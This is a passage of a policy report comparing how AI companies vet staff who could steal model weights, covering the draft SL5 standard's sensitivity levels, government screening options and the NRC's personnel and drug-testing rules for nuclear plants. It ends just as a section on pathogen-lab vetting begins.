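Companies were tightening their checks before any of these rules existed. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had begun screening employees and potential hires more strictly because of fears about Chinese espionage. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which relayed the report, attributed the claim to people who worked directly with the companies. The venture capital firm Sequoia had urged some of its portfolio companies to do the same. The report also mentioned worries that such screening would feed xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian ancestry.

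Anthropic has made the most public claims about its staff measures. In 2025 it announced "multiple clearance levels" for employees, role-based permissions, education about insider risk and rewards for reporting risks internally, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. The clearance levels concern which classes of company data an employee may see and are not government security clearances. The device sweeps in the headline became more relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI found a recorder in its own conference room.

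By November 2026, Anthropic had told the Financial Times that it had strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). This is the company's own account, and it does not define "strict", which could mean a check of identity and references or an inquiry close to a government clearance. It also does not specify whether monitoring extends beyond work accounts.

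Anthropic's stock-market filing is somewhat better evidence because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Constantin quoted a passage in which the company wrote that people had already tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts. The passage does not give the number of attempts or indicate whether any succeeded. Anthropic also warns in the filing that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data, as CBS News noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so this warning is weaker evidence that such pressure has occurred.

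A thorough identity check guards against false applicants but not against pressure on existing staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed delaying the first stage of training a new model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of weights. Such a long delay is expensive and suggests that the company took the threat seriously. There is no public information on how much of the work concerned employees rather than networks and machines.

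OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from the agencies that run government vetting and counterintelligence. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. It has since hired from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Constantin drew these details from the Financial Times, which relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans.

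Such recruits know how foreign intelligence services approach people and what warning signs look like in practice. They also come from institutions where employees accept intrusive questions as a condition of service and written rules govern how the answers are used. A private company can ask the same questions without having any rules about how it uses the answers.

Some measures restrict movement without judging anyone's character. According to the same report, Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented" areas for sensitive work. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* recounts an earlier Financial Times report that by 2025 the company had already installed fingerprint scanners and restricted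 who could see or discuss new algorithms and products.

OpenAI's experience also shows why such descriptions need checking. More than a year after the report of fingerprint scanners and restricted projects, Reuters cited sources who described wide access to the company's code, an account OpenAI partly disputes. Both reports could be accurate, since a company can lock a room while leaving the same information in a shared repository. Only an insider or an auditor with access to the systems can check who is able to open the files.

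OpenAI also trains employees to recognise approaches by spies. In one scenario, a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground befriends an employee there and starts asking about work. People familiar with the sessions told Mint that company leaders had also warned of offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and attempts at seduction, and that staff at Anthropic and Google had received similar warnings. Training of this kind asks employees to be alert in their private lives but does not prohibit any private activity.

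## The SL5 standard's five levels of staff vetting

The European code requires background checks without specifying what they must include, and AI companies publish little about their own checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft industry standard, is much more detailed. It proposes that a company sort all its jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with screening, monitoring and personal obligations that increase with the level. The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026, and is not binding.

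The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit project behind the draft, started in March 2025 and is housed at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US organisation. One of the task force's working groups deals with personnel security, according to the institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, but they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

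The task force wants companies to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to SL5 within six months of choosing to, but it is not asking them to adopt it today. This first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialised chips and a vetted workforce. SL5 is RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how such a state could recruit agents at every level of a company's staff while its hackers attacked the network. This is a reason to grade every job, as the draft does, and not only the engineering jobs.

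### How a job gets its level

Each job has a vetting level, and whoever holds the job must meet that level's requirements. The company sets the level according to the access the job gives to "covered models" and security-critical infrastructure, and reviews it every year and whenever the job's duties or access change significantly. Covered models are those whose capabilities pass a threshold the company chooses, so a company that sets a high threshold will have fewer sensitive jobs.

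SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access. SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights, and the company divides their access into compartments. The standard leaves the exact boundaries between levels to a separate document, the SenL Framework. Outside developers, whom an employee-only scheme would miss, also receive levels.

Grading jobs by access can set too low a level for staff who have valuable knowledge but limited permissions. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research among the assets that need protection, but their stated basis for grading a job does not include research knowledge. A researcher who knows a valuable training method but cannot open the weights might therefore get a low level, unless the framework provides otherwise.

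| Level | Screening | Duties added by the access agreement | Entry to the most secure areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure packet and baseline checks; repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality; acceptance of monitoring | With an escort |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure packet | Same as SenL-1 | With an escort |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | With an escort |
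| SenL-4 | Disclosure packet; interviews with the person and referees | Notice of travel; acknowledgement of the two-person rule | With an escort |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4; repeated every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Without an escort, but never alone |

### The disclosure packet and the interviews

Every employee, even at SenL-1, completes a "Private SF-86", a packet modeled on the US government's clearance questionnaire. The company may use only sources that a private employer can lawfully consult. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, interviewers also question the employee and referees about the employee's character and reliability. Interviews can reveal facts that are not in any database, but their value depends partly on who chooses the referees, which the standard does not specify.

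If the company gave the packet to everyone, it would hold a detailed personal file on each member of staff, including many who have no access to the weights. Those files would be as tempting to a foreign intelligence service as the government's own SF-86 records.

Employees at the bottom level are rescreened every 18 months and those at the top every 13, so over five years they would go through three and four repeat screenings respectively. The levels differ far more in their interviews than in this timetable. Both intervals are short by government standards. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, calls for a new investigation in the fifth year for a top secret clearance and in the tenth for a secret one, according to the rule reproduced in Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)*. RAND recommends an even shorter interval for weights, of six months.

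A company must also rescreen people who move to a higher level and people whose behaviour triggers a monitoring alert. If it grants access before screening is complete, it must add other safeguards in the meantime.

### Duties that reach outside work

The access agreement contains most of the rules on staff's private lives. At the two lowest levels, staff promise confidentiality and acknowledge that the company monitors them. From SenL-3 up, they must also report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, and from SenL-4 up, they must give notice of travel. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the employee leaves. Staff sign the agreement again at least once a year and after rescreening or a change of level.

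The standard names these duties without defining them. "Foreign contact reporting" could cover only officials and people acting for them, or every friend and relative abroad. The broader reading would burden immigrant employees much more than others and produce many reports about families. Travel notification could mean telling the security team about a trip or waiting for its approval, though the word "notification" suggests the first.

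The restrictions on former employees are equally unsettled. A custodian who leaves no longer has the weights but still knows how the company protects them. Requiring former custodians to keep those protections secret would address that risk directly. A ban on working for a competitor would burden them far more, and its main benefit might be commercial.

Alfozan's case shows how much depends on where the company draws the line for SenL-3. He worked on OpenAI's product team, a job that might well fall into SenL-2. At that level he would have had no duty under the access agreement to report his contacts with Saudi officials, and no limit on his role at a venture capital firm. Placing product engineers in SenL-3 would have covered both, but it would also have imposed the same duties on many colleagues who have no access to weights.

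Monitoring also intensifies with each level. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, the company periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts. At SenL-5, it closely watches what custodians do on the restricted systems. A team drawn from information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security reviews signs of risk and can suspend a person's access.

The standard supplements a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance on insider threats goes further into workplace behaviour than the standard does. NIST recommends using personnel records because some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with colleagues. It also warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns, and advises companies to involve lawyers. A search for disgruntled employees would also tend to flag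 harmless critics.

### Unescorted entry and the two-person rule

Under the draft, weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. The enclaves are part of a larger internal network with no outside connection. All equipment on that network, and every place where staff use it, must be inside a "Red Zone", an area that meets US government construction standards for rooms holding intelligence secrets.

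Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. These rules make it hard for one person to attach a device to a server unseen.

A second form of the two-person rule applies to commands. Each company lists the actions that need two approvals, especially operations involving covered models or the encryption keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between them, so that neither can act alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider this protection particularly important because private vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries. It fails if both people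 cooperate in a theft, so NIST advises companies to consider rotating the pairs.

The entry rule may be difficult to reconcile with keeping SenL-5 to a small group of custodians. Red Zones can include remote offices, for instance in San Francisco, where researchers use the internal network for ordinary development work. Those researchers would all need SenL-5 to enter without an escort. Giving it to them would spread the most intrusive vetting across the research staff and enlarge the group that a foreign service could usefully recruit from. If the company keeps SenL-5 small, its custodians will spend much of their time escorting colleagues.

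### A researcher changes jobs

Suppose a researcher has a product-team job that her company rates SenL-2, and she applies for a job with direct access to weights, rated SenL-5. (Both ratings are assumptions, since the standard does not assign a level to either job.) She has already completed the disclosure packet, signed a confidentiality agreement and acknowledged monitoring. Her access agreement lets her advise a friend's start-up at weekends and visit her parents abroad without telling the security team.

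Applying for the new job triggers another screening, this time with interviews. If she passes, she signs a longer agreement. She must now report foreign contacts and give notice before visiting her parents, and the company may restrict or end her work for the start-up. Some of her obligations will continue after she resigns. The company will screen her again after 13 months.

She can enter the Red Zone without an escort but cannot be there alone, and sensitive operations on the weights need a second person's approval. The standard prohibits interactive coding inside the enclaves, so she cannot experiment freely despite her direct access. Her code runs there only after the company has tested and cryptographically signed it. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection would also make it hard for her to send out a copy of the weights, even if the interviewers had misjudged her. If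 the company had rated the job SenL-4, she would have had similar interviews and most of the same duties, but would still have needed an escort.

Suppose an interviewer learns that she has large gambling debts, or that her brother works for a foreign ministry. The standard does not specify whether either fact would disqualify her, whether she could respond before the company decided, or whether she could keep her old job if she failed the screening for the new one.

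### Criteria, appeals and private conduct

Thiergart and colleagues leave the adjudication criteria to the SenL Framework, which they date to November 2025 and list at an address on the task force's website. In January 2026 Luis Cosio, one of the standard's co-authors, wrote on Hacker News as luiscosio that the framework was among the project's published material. He described it as a way to label a company's assets, including weights, training data and deployment settings, and to set rules on who may access them and what monitoring applies. Such labels determine how much vetting a job needs, but a company also needs criteria for judging applicants.

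The SL5 standard supplies no screening criteria. The underlying NIST control requires each organisation to establish criteria for its jobs, and the standard adds nothing specific to AI. Two companies could therefore give the same applicant the same packet and reach opposite decisions without departing from the standard's text.

The personnel controls do not mention an appeal either, and the draft does not list one among the framework's contents, which are definitions of the levels, vetting procedures, adjudication criteria and operational safeguards. The omission matters most when the company suspends someone's access because of a warning sign. A quick suspension is a sensible precaution while the facts are unclear, but a weight custodian cannot do her job without access, so a suspension with no review or time limit could amount to dismissal.

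The standard lists foreign contacts, travel, second jobs and criminal records as relevant private conduct. It does not mention debt, drug use, personal relationships or political activity, and it has no general test for when behaviour outside work is relevant to the job. Yet the packet is a "comprehensive background disclosure form", so a company would probably learn about many of these matters. Without a stated link between each fact and the risk to the weights, the decision could depend on what the person reading the file disapproves of.

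Thiergart and colleagues also have not settled what screening should count as equivalent for people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. They question whether companies can lawfully monitor staff this way in California and Illinois, whose privacy laws are stricter than those of most states. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, so a scheme that could not operate there would miss many of the people it was meant to cover.

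The draft presents no results from a company that has used the five levels. The task force based the intervals and the division of duties on its own judgement and that of the experts it consulted. Nobody has published an estimate of how many trustworthy employees the scheme would reject.

### A private path and a government path

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs", but they doubt that it is strong enough. The draft's first open question is whether private vetting can ever be enough at SL5, or whether the government must take part. They suggest that the government could take part through classified contracts, information sharing, or new legal authority.

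A company's own checks may not catch a candidate placed by a capable intelligence service. The company can confirm a degree, call a former employer and search court records, but the service expects those checks and prepares its candidate to pass them. The evidence that would expose such a candidate, such as an intercepted message or a defector's account, is usually in government files that the company cannot search.

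A later text of the standard gives the government a more definite role. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the update to 4 June 2026 and keeps the version number 0.1. In this working copy, the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* calls vetting at the highest levels "an active area of research" and sets out two ways to do it.

On the government path, officials would investigate staff and decide who passes, using their existing powers for clearances. The government's timetable for reinvestigation would replace the intervals of 13 to 18 months. The task force expects this path to give the strongest assurance, but it requires the government's cooperation and perhaps a new law. The private path is the SenL scheme. Companies could start it on their own, though the task force thinks it would benefit greatly from government information.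 Companies that volunteer could receive some of that information under NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of the same month.

The choice of path affects employees as well as security. Government officials would probably apply the clearance system's written criteria and review procedures, while a company on the private path would have to create its own. A rejection based on secret evidence would still be hard to contest.

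The revised screening rule no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews. The task force may not have dropped them, because the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the same working copy, still describes interviews at the top two levels. The entry rule has also become less clear, because the revised text refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, while the overview still requires SenL-5 for the much larger Red Zones. Limiting the strictest vetting to the enclaves would reduce the pressure to put most researchers in SenL-5. *Open Questions* still includes the doubt about private vetting, along with the questions about foreign staff and state privacy law.

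### Nevo's proposal for a national sprint

The government could also design the screening, regardless of who carries it out. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights, calls for a national effort, led by the White House, to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years. Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security on their own, because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and because a company that pays for strong protection can fall behind rivals that do not. The argument also applies to vetting, since a developer that interviews every applicant's referees may lose good candidates to a competitor that makes an offer the same week.

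Nevo would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. The first agency helps private companies defend their systems, and the second conducts background investigations for clearances. The process would also account for how quickly companies need to hire. A common process would reduce the competitive penalty if all the leading companies used it. Nevo leaves open whether the government should eventually require the screening tools, reward companies for using them or keep their use voluntary. The essay does not propose criteria for rejecting applicants or a way for them to appeal.

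Under the personnel plan, government agencies would also help companies harden every route to the weights, including those that insiders use, so that no one could copy or alter a model alone. Elsewhere in the essay, Nevo proposes that government teams attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, sometimes using an insider's credentials. Neither RAND's report nor the SL5 draft offers evidence of how much a disloyal employee could take after passing every check. These attacks would provide it, though they would not test whether the screening picks out the right people.

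Nevo would also give employees a clear procedure for contacting government agencies when they notice suspicious activity or receive threats. The few who could undermine a system's security on their own might eventually get special protection. These measures would support the duty to report foreign contacts, which depends on staff expecting help when they come forward.

Some of this screening may conflict with employment law. Nevo accepts that Congress or the states might have to create exceptions, and cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates security at nuclear power plants.

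## Access rules for nuclear power plant workers

Companies that run US nuclear power plants investigate their own workers and decide who may enter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Nevo cites as a precedent, sets detailed, binding rules for this vetting and inspects compliance. AI companies on the SL5 draft's private path would do similar vetting without binding rules or an inspector.

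The main rule is section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*). It requires companies to have "high assurance" that the people they admit are "trustworthy and reliable" and pose no unreasonable risk, including a risk of sabotage that releases radiation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened access through advisories and orders (NRC, *Access Authorization*). The orders led to more thorough background investigations (Federal Register, 2009), and the NRC issued the current version of the rule in 2009.

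### Who needs authorisation

Unescorted access is permission to go unaccompanied into a plant's protected area or the vital areas inside it, which contain the most important equipment. Everyone, including contractors, must pass the vetting to receive it. The rule also covers people who never enter the plant but whose jobs let them "take actions by electronic means, either on site or remotely" that could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. A network administrator working from home therefore goes through the same investigation as a mechanic at the plant. Guards and the officials who decide on access go through it too.

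A contractor may carry out some of the checks, but only the power company can grant access. For each vital area, a manager must approve a list of people who still need to enter it and renew that approval at least every 31 days. The European AI code allows six months between comparable reviews.

### The background investigation

No check may begin without the applicant's signed consent. Applicants can withdraw consent at any time, but this ends their application, and other power companies can see that they withdrew. Applicants have a right to review the information collected about them and correct mistakes.

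The company then confirms the applicant's identity. It validates the social security number, checks a foreign national's claimed immigration status, and compares the identity with any fingerprint results it has. Immigration databases can give misleading results, so a February 2026 NRC notice lets companies use other methods, including "evaluating an accumulation of information".

The work history covers three years. The company must question every employer from the most recent year and, for the two years before that, the employer the applicant worked for longest in each month. It must also establish what the applicant did while unemployed. If a former employer does not answer within three business days, the company records this and confirms the job through another source. Three years is short for catching a planted insider, because an intelligence service can easily have its candidate work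 ordinary jobs for that long.

Companies use credit checks to find misused identity numbers as well as financial trouble. If someone has lived abroad and lacks seven years of US credit history, the nuclear rule says the company must seek information in the other country and document its attempts. The company then judges the result, so having little US credit history does not automatically exclude an immigrant. The SL5 draft does not specify what screening would be equivalent for foreign staff.

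The company also asks referees about the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. The applicant's relatives and household members cannot be referees, but the rule does not require the company to find referees the applicant did not suggest.

A companion section, eCFR's *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*, governs the criminal record check. The company sends fingerprints to the NRC, which arranges a search of FBI records. The section's text at FindLaw forbids discrimination by race, religion, national origin, sex or age in this process. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act's section on these checks in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, so the NRC (2012) extended them to reactors that do not generate power. Under the SL5 draft, by contrast, an AI company could use only the sources open to any private employer.

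Power companies also give the FBI's Threat Screening Center the names of people with access to their plants, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise the rules. The government can then compare the names with its own files without sharing those files with the companies. An AI company could make the same arrangement if the government agreed.

### Psychological assessment and the decision

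Before someone first receives access, a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist must assess how any psychological characteristics might affect their reliability. The applicant takes a standardised test, and the clinician decides what score on each scale will trigger an interview. Applicants for the most critical jobs have an interview whatever their scores. The assessment concerns only present reliability, whereas the pathogen rules treat mental health history as a possible ground for exclusion.

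A reviewing official at the power company then decides whether to grant access. The official cannot grant it until all the required information is in, but can refuse it as soon as something disqualifying appears. Section 73.56 relies on the official's judgement of the entire record and does not list the debts, offences or test results that should disqualify a person, so two plants could reach different decisions about the same applicant.

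The rule compensates for this discretion partly by requiring oversight of the people who exercise it. Reviewing officials, background screeners and the clinicians who conduct the assessments all undergo vetting. People independent of the access programme's management must audit each company's entire programme about every 24 months. The SL5 draft also lacks adjudication criteria, and it has no comparable outside rules on who may judge.

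Those who pass face further checks for as long as they keep their access:

| Check | Most workers | Critical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record and credit history | Every 5 years | Every 3 years |
| Psychological reassessment | Only after more than a year without access | Every 5 years |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year |
| Training in observing colleagues | Every year | Every year |

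Critical jobs include reactor operators, armed guards, staff who search for contraband, managers who grant access, plant network administrators, and the IT staff who secure those networks. If the company misses a recheck deadline, it must withdraw the worker's access until the recheck is complete.

These intervals are much longer than the SL5 draft's 13 to 18 months or RAND's six months. The nuclear rule depends more on colleagues and on workers' own reports to reveal problems between formal checks.

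### Reports about colleagues and about oneself

Every worker under the rule must watch colleagues for signs of danger and report any concern about "questionable behavior patterns or activities of others" to the reviewing official, a supervisor or another designated manager. This system is called behavioural observation. New workers take a course and pass an examination before receiving access.

Workers must report a colleague's questionable behavior if it could affect safety or security, even if it happens outside the plant. The reviewing official must then immediately reassess the colleague's access and, if there is reason to doubt the person's reliability, withdraw or terminate it during the investigation. The rule does not define "questionable", so workers may report a colleague who is unusual but not dangerous. A similarly vague rule at an AI company would give foreign-born engineers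 good reason to fear being reported.

Workers must also promptly report "any legal action(s) taken by a law enforcement authority or court of law" against them that could lead to imprisonment or a court order, or that "requires a court appearance". This includes arrests, indictments, charges and convictions, but not minor matters such as parking violations and speeding tickets. The company must explain this duty in writing before it grants access, and failure to report is sufficient cause to refuse or end access.

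The reviewing official must evaluate the report on the day it arrives and decide again whether the person should have access. A worker who honestly reports an arrest may keep his access, because an arrest does not automatically disqualify him. Hiding the arrest gives the company a separate reason to remove him.

Section 73.56 does not require workers to report foreign contacts, travel or second jobs, all of which appear in the SL5 draft's access agreements. The draft checks criminal records but does not require staff to report their own arrests. Section 73.56 would not have required Alfozan to report his contacts with Saudi officials, and his arrest came after the alleged recording had ended. Copying the arrest-reporting rule would help an AI company more with violence, fraud or addiction than with recruitment by a foreign state.

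The NRC has proposed a way to check whether workers report their arrests. A power company could join Rap Back, an FBI service that sends an alert when police arrest someone whose fingerprints are on file. A manager might then learn of an arrest within days, even if the worker didn't report it. Companies that enrolled would not have to repeat their own criminal record checks as often.

### Drug and alcohol tests

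The fitness-for-duty rules, in Part 26 of the same title, require tests before access, at random, when there is a specific cause, and as follow-up. The annual random testing rate is 50 percent of the workforce. If that means one test a year for every two workers, and each draw includes everyone, about 61 percent of workers would not be picked in a given year. At the 25 percent rate the NRC has proposed for most power-company employees, about 78 percent would not be picked.

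Random tests can detect drug or alcohol use that colleagues have not noticed. Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*, describes a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who took a random test on 17 July 2025. Two days later, before the result arrived, he performed licensed duties at the reactor. On 28 July the laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the federal limit. He tested positive again two months later while trying to regain access.

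Cheating on a drug test carries a heavier penalty than failing one. The Watts Bar operator was able to seek readmission after testing positive, but anyone who tries to cheat faces permanent denial of access, according to NRC's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023). Cheating includes refusing to give a specimen, adding a chemical to it, or handing over someone else's urine. The heavier penalty has a security rationale, since cheating shows that a person is willing to defeat a safeguard on purpose. An AI company could likewise punish an employee more severely for lying to its vetting team than for the debt or outside job that the lie concealed.

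Power companies also check the accuracy of drug-testing laboratories by sending them at least ten prepared samples every quarter that look like ordinary specimens. The NRC reports that these samples reveal unsatisfactory laboratory work every year. In April 2022, for example, a laboratory missed an opioid in a prepared sample because an employee had entered the wrong testing code. A company could check its background screening in a similar way, by submitting invented applicants with false employment records and counting how many its screeners catch.

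### Review of a refusal, and records that follow the worker

A company that denies or revokes a worker's access must tell the worker why. If the decision could affect employment, the worker can provide further information and request an "impartial and independent internal management review". If the worker asks in writing, the company must also promptly hand over the information behind the decision, though it may remove the names of sources. The worker has no access during the review.

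That is considerably more than RAND's scheme or the SL5 draft offers, but the reviewer still works for the company that made the decision. Managers may hesitate to overrule a security colleague because they would be blamed for readmitting the worker. A worker accused by an unnamed colleague may also struggle to show that the colleague was mistaken or hostile.

When a power company investigates an applicant and has a signed release, other power companies must provide any information they hold about an earlier refusal or unfavourable termination of the applicant's access. Applicants must also disclose these themselves, and leaving one out is sufficient cause to refuse access. If a company discovers something damaging about a person who has access elsewhere, it must inform the reviewing official there on the same day.

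A worker who is refused access at one plant cannot enter any other plant, even with an escort, until a company has completed the full initial vetting again. The rule also covers supervised electronic work. The next company can grant access despite the earlier refusal, so the worker can try again with better evidence. A worker who cheats on a drug test, however, is banned permanently.

If a company withdraws access because a check is running late through no fault of the worker, it must not enter the withdrawal in the shared record as a refusal. Once the worker passes the check, the company must delete anything that would link the worker to the withdrawal.

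AI companies have no shared record of access refusals like the nuclear industry's. The nuclear system shows that companies can share refusals without making each one a lifetime ban, but those companies all follow the same legal definitions. AI developers also compete intensely for researchers, and one could damage a rival by recording a departing researcher as untrustworthy. A shared AI record would therefore need an outside body to review contested entries.

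### What the test figures can prove

Moltzen reports that power companies recorded 1,174 failed drug and alcohol tests in 2025, the highest total in five years, and caught 293 people trying to cheat. The figures come from an NRC presentation. The NRC's earlier slides give higher cheating totals for 2017, 2018 and 2019, with a peak of 307, although Moltzen calls the 2025 number a record.

The latest total does not give a failure rate without the number of people tested in 2025. In 2018, however, power companies tested 145,798 people, of whom 1,185, or about 0.8 percent, tested positive or refused a test, according to draft NRC figures published by SAMHSA (2019), the US agency for substance abuse and mental health. Companies found almost 70 percent of these failures before granting access and the remaining 360 or so at other stages.

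Older data allow a comparison between random selection and suspicion. NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000* gives these results:

| Reason for test | Tests | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 68,333 | 965 | 1.41% |
| Random | 51,955 | 204 | 0.39% |
| Specific cause | 883 | 138 | 15.6% |

Tests for a specific cause were about forty times as likely to be positive as random tests, so the grounds for ordering them were informative. But 745 of the 883 tests for cause were negative, and random testing identified more people in total. An AI company that investigated only reported employees would miss people like the Watts Bar operator, and most of those it investigated might be innocent. The proportion of innocent people could be much higher than the proportion of negative tests at nuclear plants, because a planned theft produces fewer visible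 signs than intoxication.

The NRC says contractors test positive for drugs or alcohol two to three times as often as power-company employees. Contractors also made at least 93 percent of the attempts to cheat on the tests each year from 2017 to 2022, mostly in tests taken before they were granted access. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* also found that contractors tested positive substantially more often in random tests. These drug and alcohol results support vetting contractors at least as carefully as employees, but they do not show that contractors are more likely to steal secrets or commit sabotage.

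The same analysis found that nuclear workers and staff regulated by US transport agencies test positive for drugs at similar rates, in both pre-employment and random tests. Psychological tests and credit checks therefore do not seem to produce a workforce with unusually few positive drug tests. They may still exclude people who are dangerous for other reasons, but drug tests cannot measure that.

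The NRC's *Summary of Fitness for Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Year 2013* warns readers about drawing conclusions from the data because the report may lack details of particular sites and events. A rising total can mean that more workers use drugs, that the industry tested more people, or that laboratories got better at detecting drugs. The data also can't show how many people cheated without being caught.

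These totals do not include workers refused access because of a criminal record, a bad credit history or a psychological assessment, and there appears to be no comparable public data on such refusals. Without it, we cannot estimate how many trustworthy people the vetting excludes. We also cannot tell from these data how many acts of sabotage the vetting prevented, because no similar group of plants operates without it.

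### The 2026 plan to loosen the rules

In June 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing several of these requirements under an order from President Trump to reduce the burden on the nuclear industry. The random testing rate would fall from 50 to 25 percent for most power-company employees. Moltzen estimates that this would mean about 12,600 fewer tests a year. Contractors, reactor operators, guards and certain supervisors would stay at 50 percent.

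The proposal would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance". The NRC considers the two equivalent in practice and wants to discourage a "zero risk" approach. The proposal would end repeat credit checks, because the NRC has concluded that they add little once someone has access and that criminal record updates and behavioural observation identify problems better. Supervisors in regular contact with a worker would no longer need to do a separate annual review.

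The NRC's reasoning is a rare official judgement on which checks are worth repeating. It deserves some weight because the agency has decades of experience, but the proposal does not report how many problems repeat credit checks uncovered. New York State similarly objected that the NRC had not provided a substantive analysis to support the lower testing rate. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a trade union, has also criticised the changes.

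Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC is also retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty and moving their most important parts into broader ones. The article says routine security inspection would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The NRC says inspectors will still examine samples of access control and fitness for duty. If power companies do fewer rechecks while inspectors spend less time on site, mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

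### What would work at a software company

The nuclear definition of access fits AI work well because it already covers people who can do damage remotely and puts network administrators in the group checked most often. An AI company could use the same test for anyone who can copy weights, change training code, or grant permission to do either. It could also easily adopt the monthly approval list, since software can produce the list and remove anyone whose manager does not renew their approval.

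Behavioural observation would be harder to transfer to AI companies. A control-room crew spends whole shifts together, while an AI researcher may work from home and see colleagues only in scheduled calls. Section 73.56 requires a yearly interview when a supervisor does not see a worker often enough to form an opinion, and an AI company could do the same. But an interview gives an employee time to prepare. Logs of how the employee uses the weights would be better evidence, and colleagues would not have to interpret one another's moods.

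Random drug tests are harder to justify at AI companies than at nuclear plants. An impaired reactor operator can make a dangerous mistake within minutes, whereas a software company can require a second person to approve a change and can often reverse it. Drug tests would also reveal little about who might steal model weights. They might be defensible for a few people who can take irreversible actions alone, but removing that ability would also protect the company against insiders who are not impaired.

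A software company could adopt the written grounds, the right to correct the file and the internal review without any new law. Regular inspection would be harder to adopt because no US agency inspects how AI companies vet their staff, so an employee would have to trust the company to follow its own procedure. Independent auditors could partly make up for this if they could read refused applicants' files and publish the number of refusals, a figure that even the nuclear system does not appear to publish.

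Nuclear regulation also allows engineering to replace some vetting. Some advanced reactors qualify for lighter rules if their designers can show that no attack within the assumed threat could cause a serious release of radiation, even if no guards or operators intervened. Their workers need no psychological assessment, and the NRC has proposed extending this exemption to other plants that meet the same test. An AI company might similarly reduce vetting for researchers whose tools cannot expose the weights. It would have to keep the strictest checks for the engineers who maintain those tools, because they could remove that protection.

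## Suitability rules for scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

The US government began vetting scientists who work with dangerous pathogens after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations in 2001. These scientists work in a much more open environment than nuclear plant staff. Much of their research takes place at universities, almost none of it is secret, and laboratories share materials and recruit staff across borders. AI research has a similar tradition of openness. Pressure for stricter checks grew after the FBI blamed an Army scientist for the attacks, but many researchers objected that further vetting would do more harm than it prevented.

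### The anthrax letters and Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. After years of investigation, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had made and sent the spores alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked with anthrax at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

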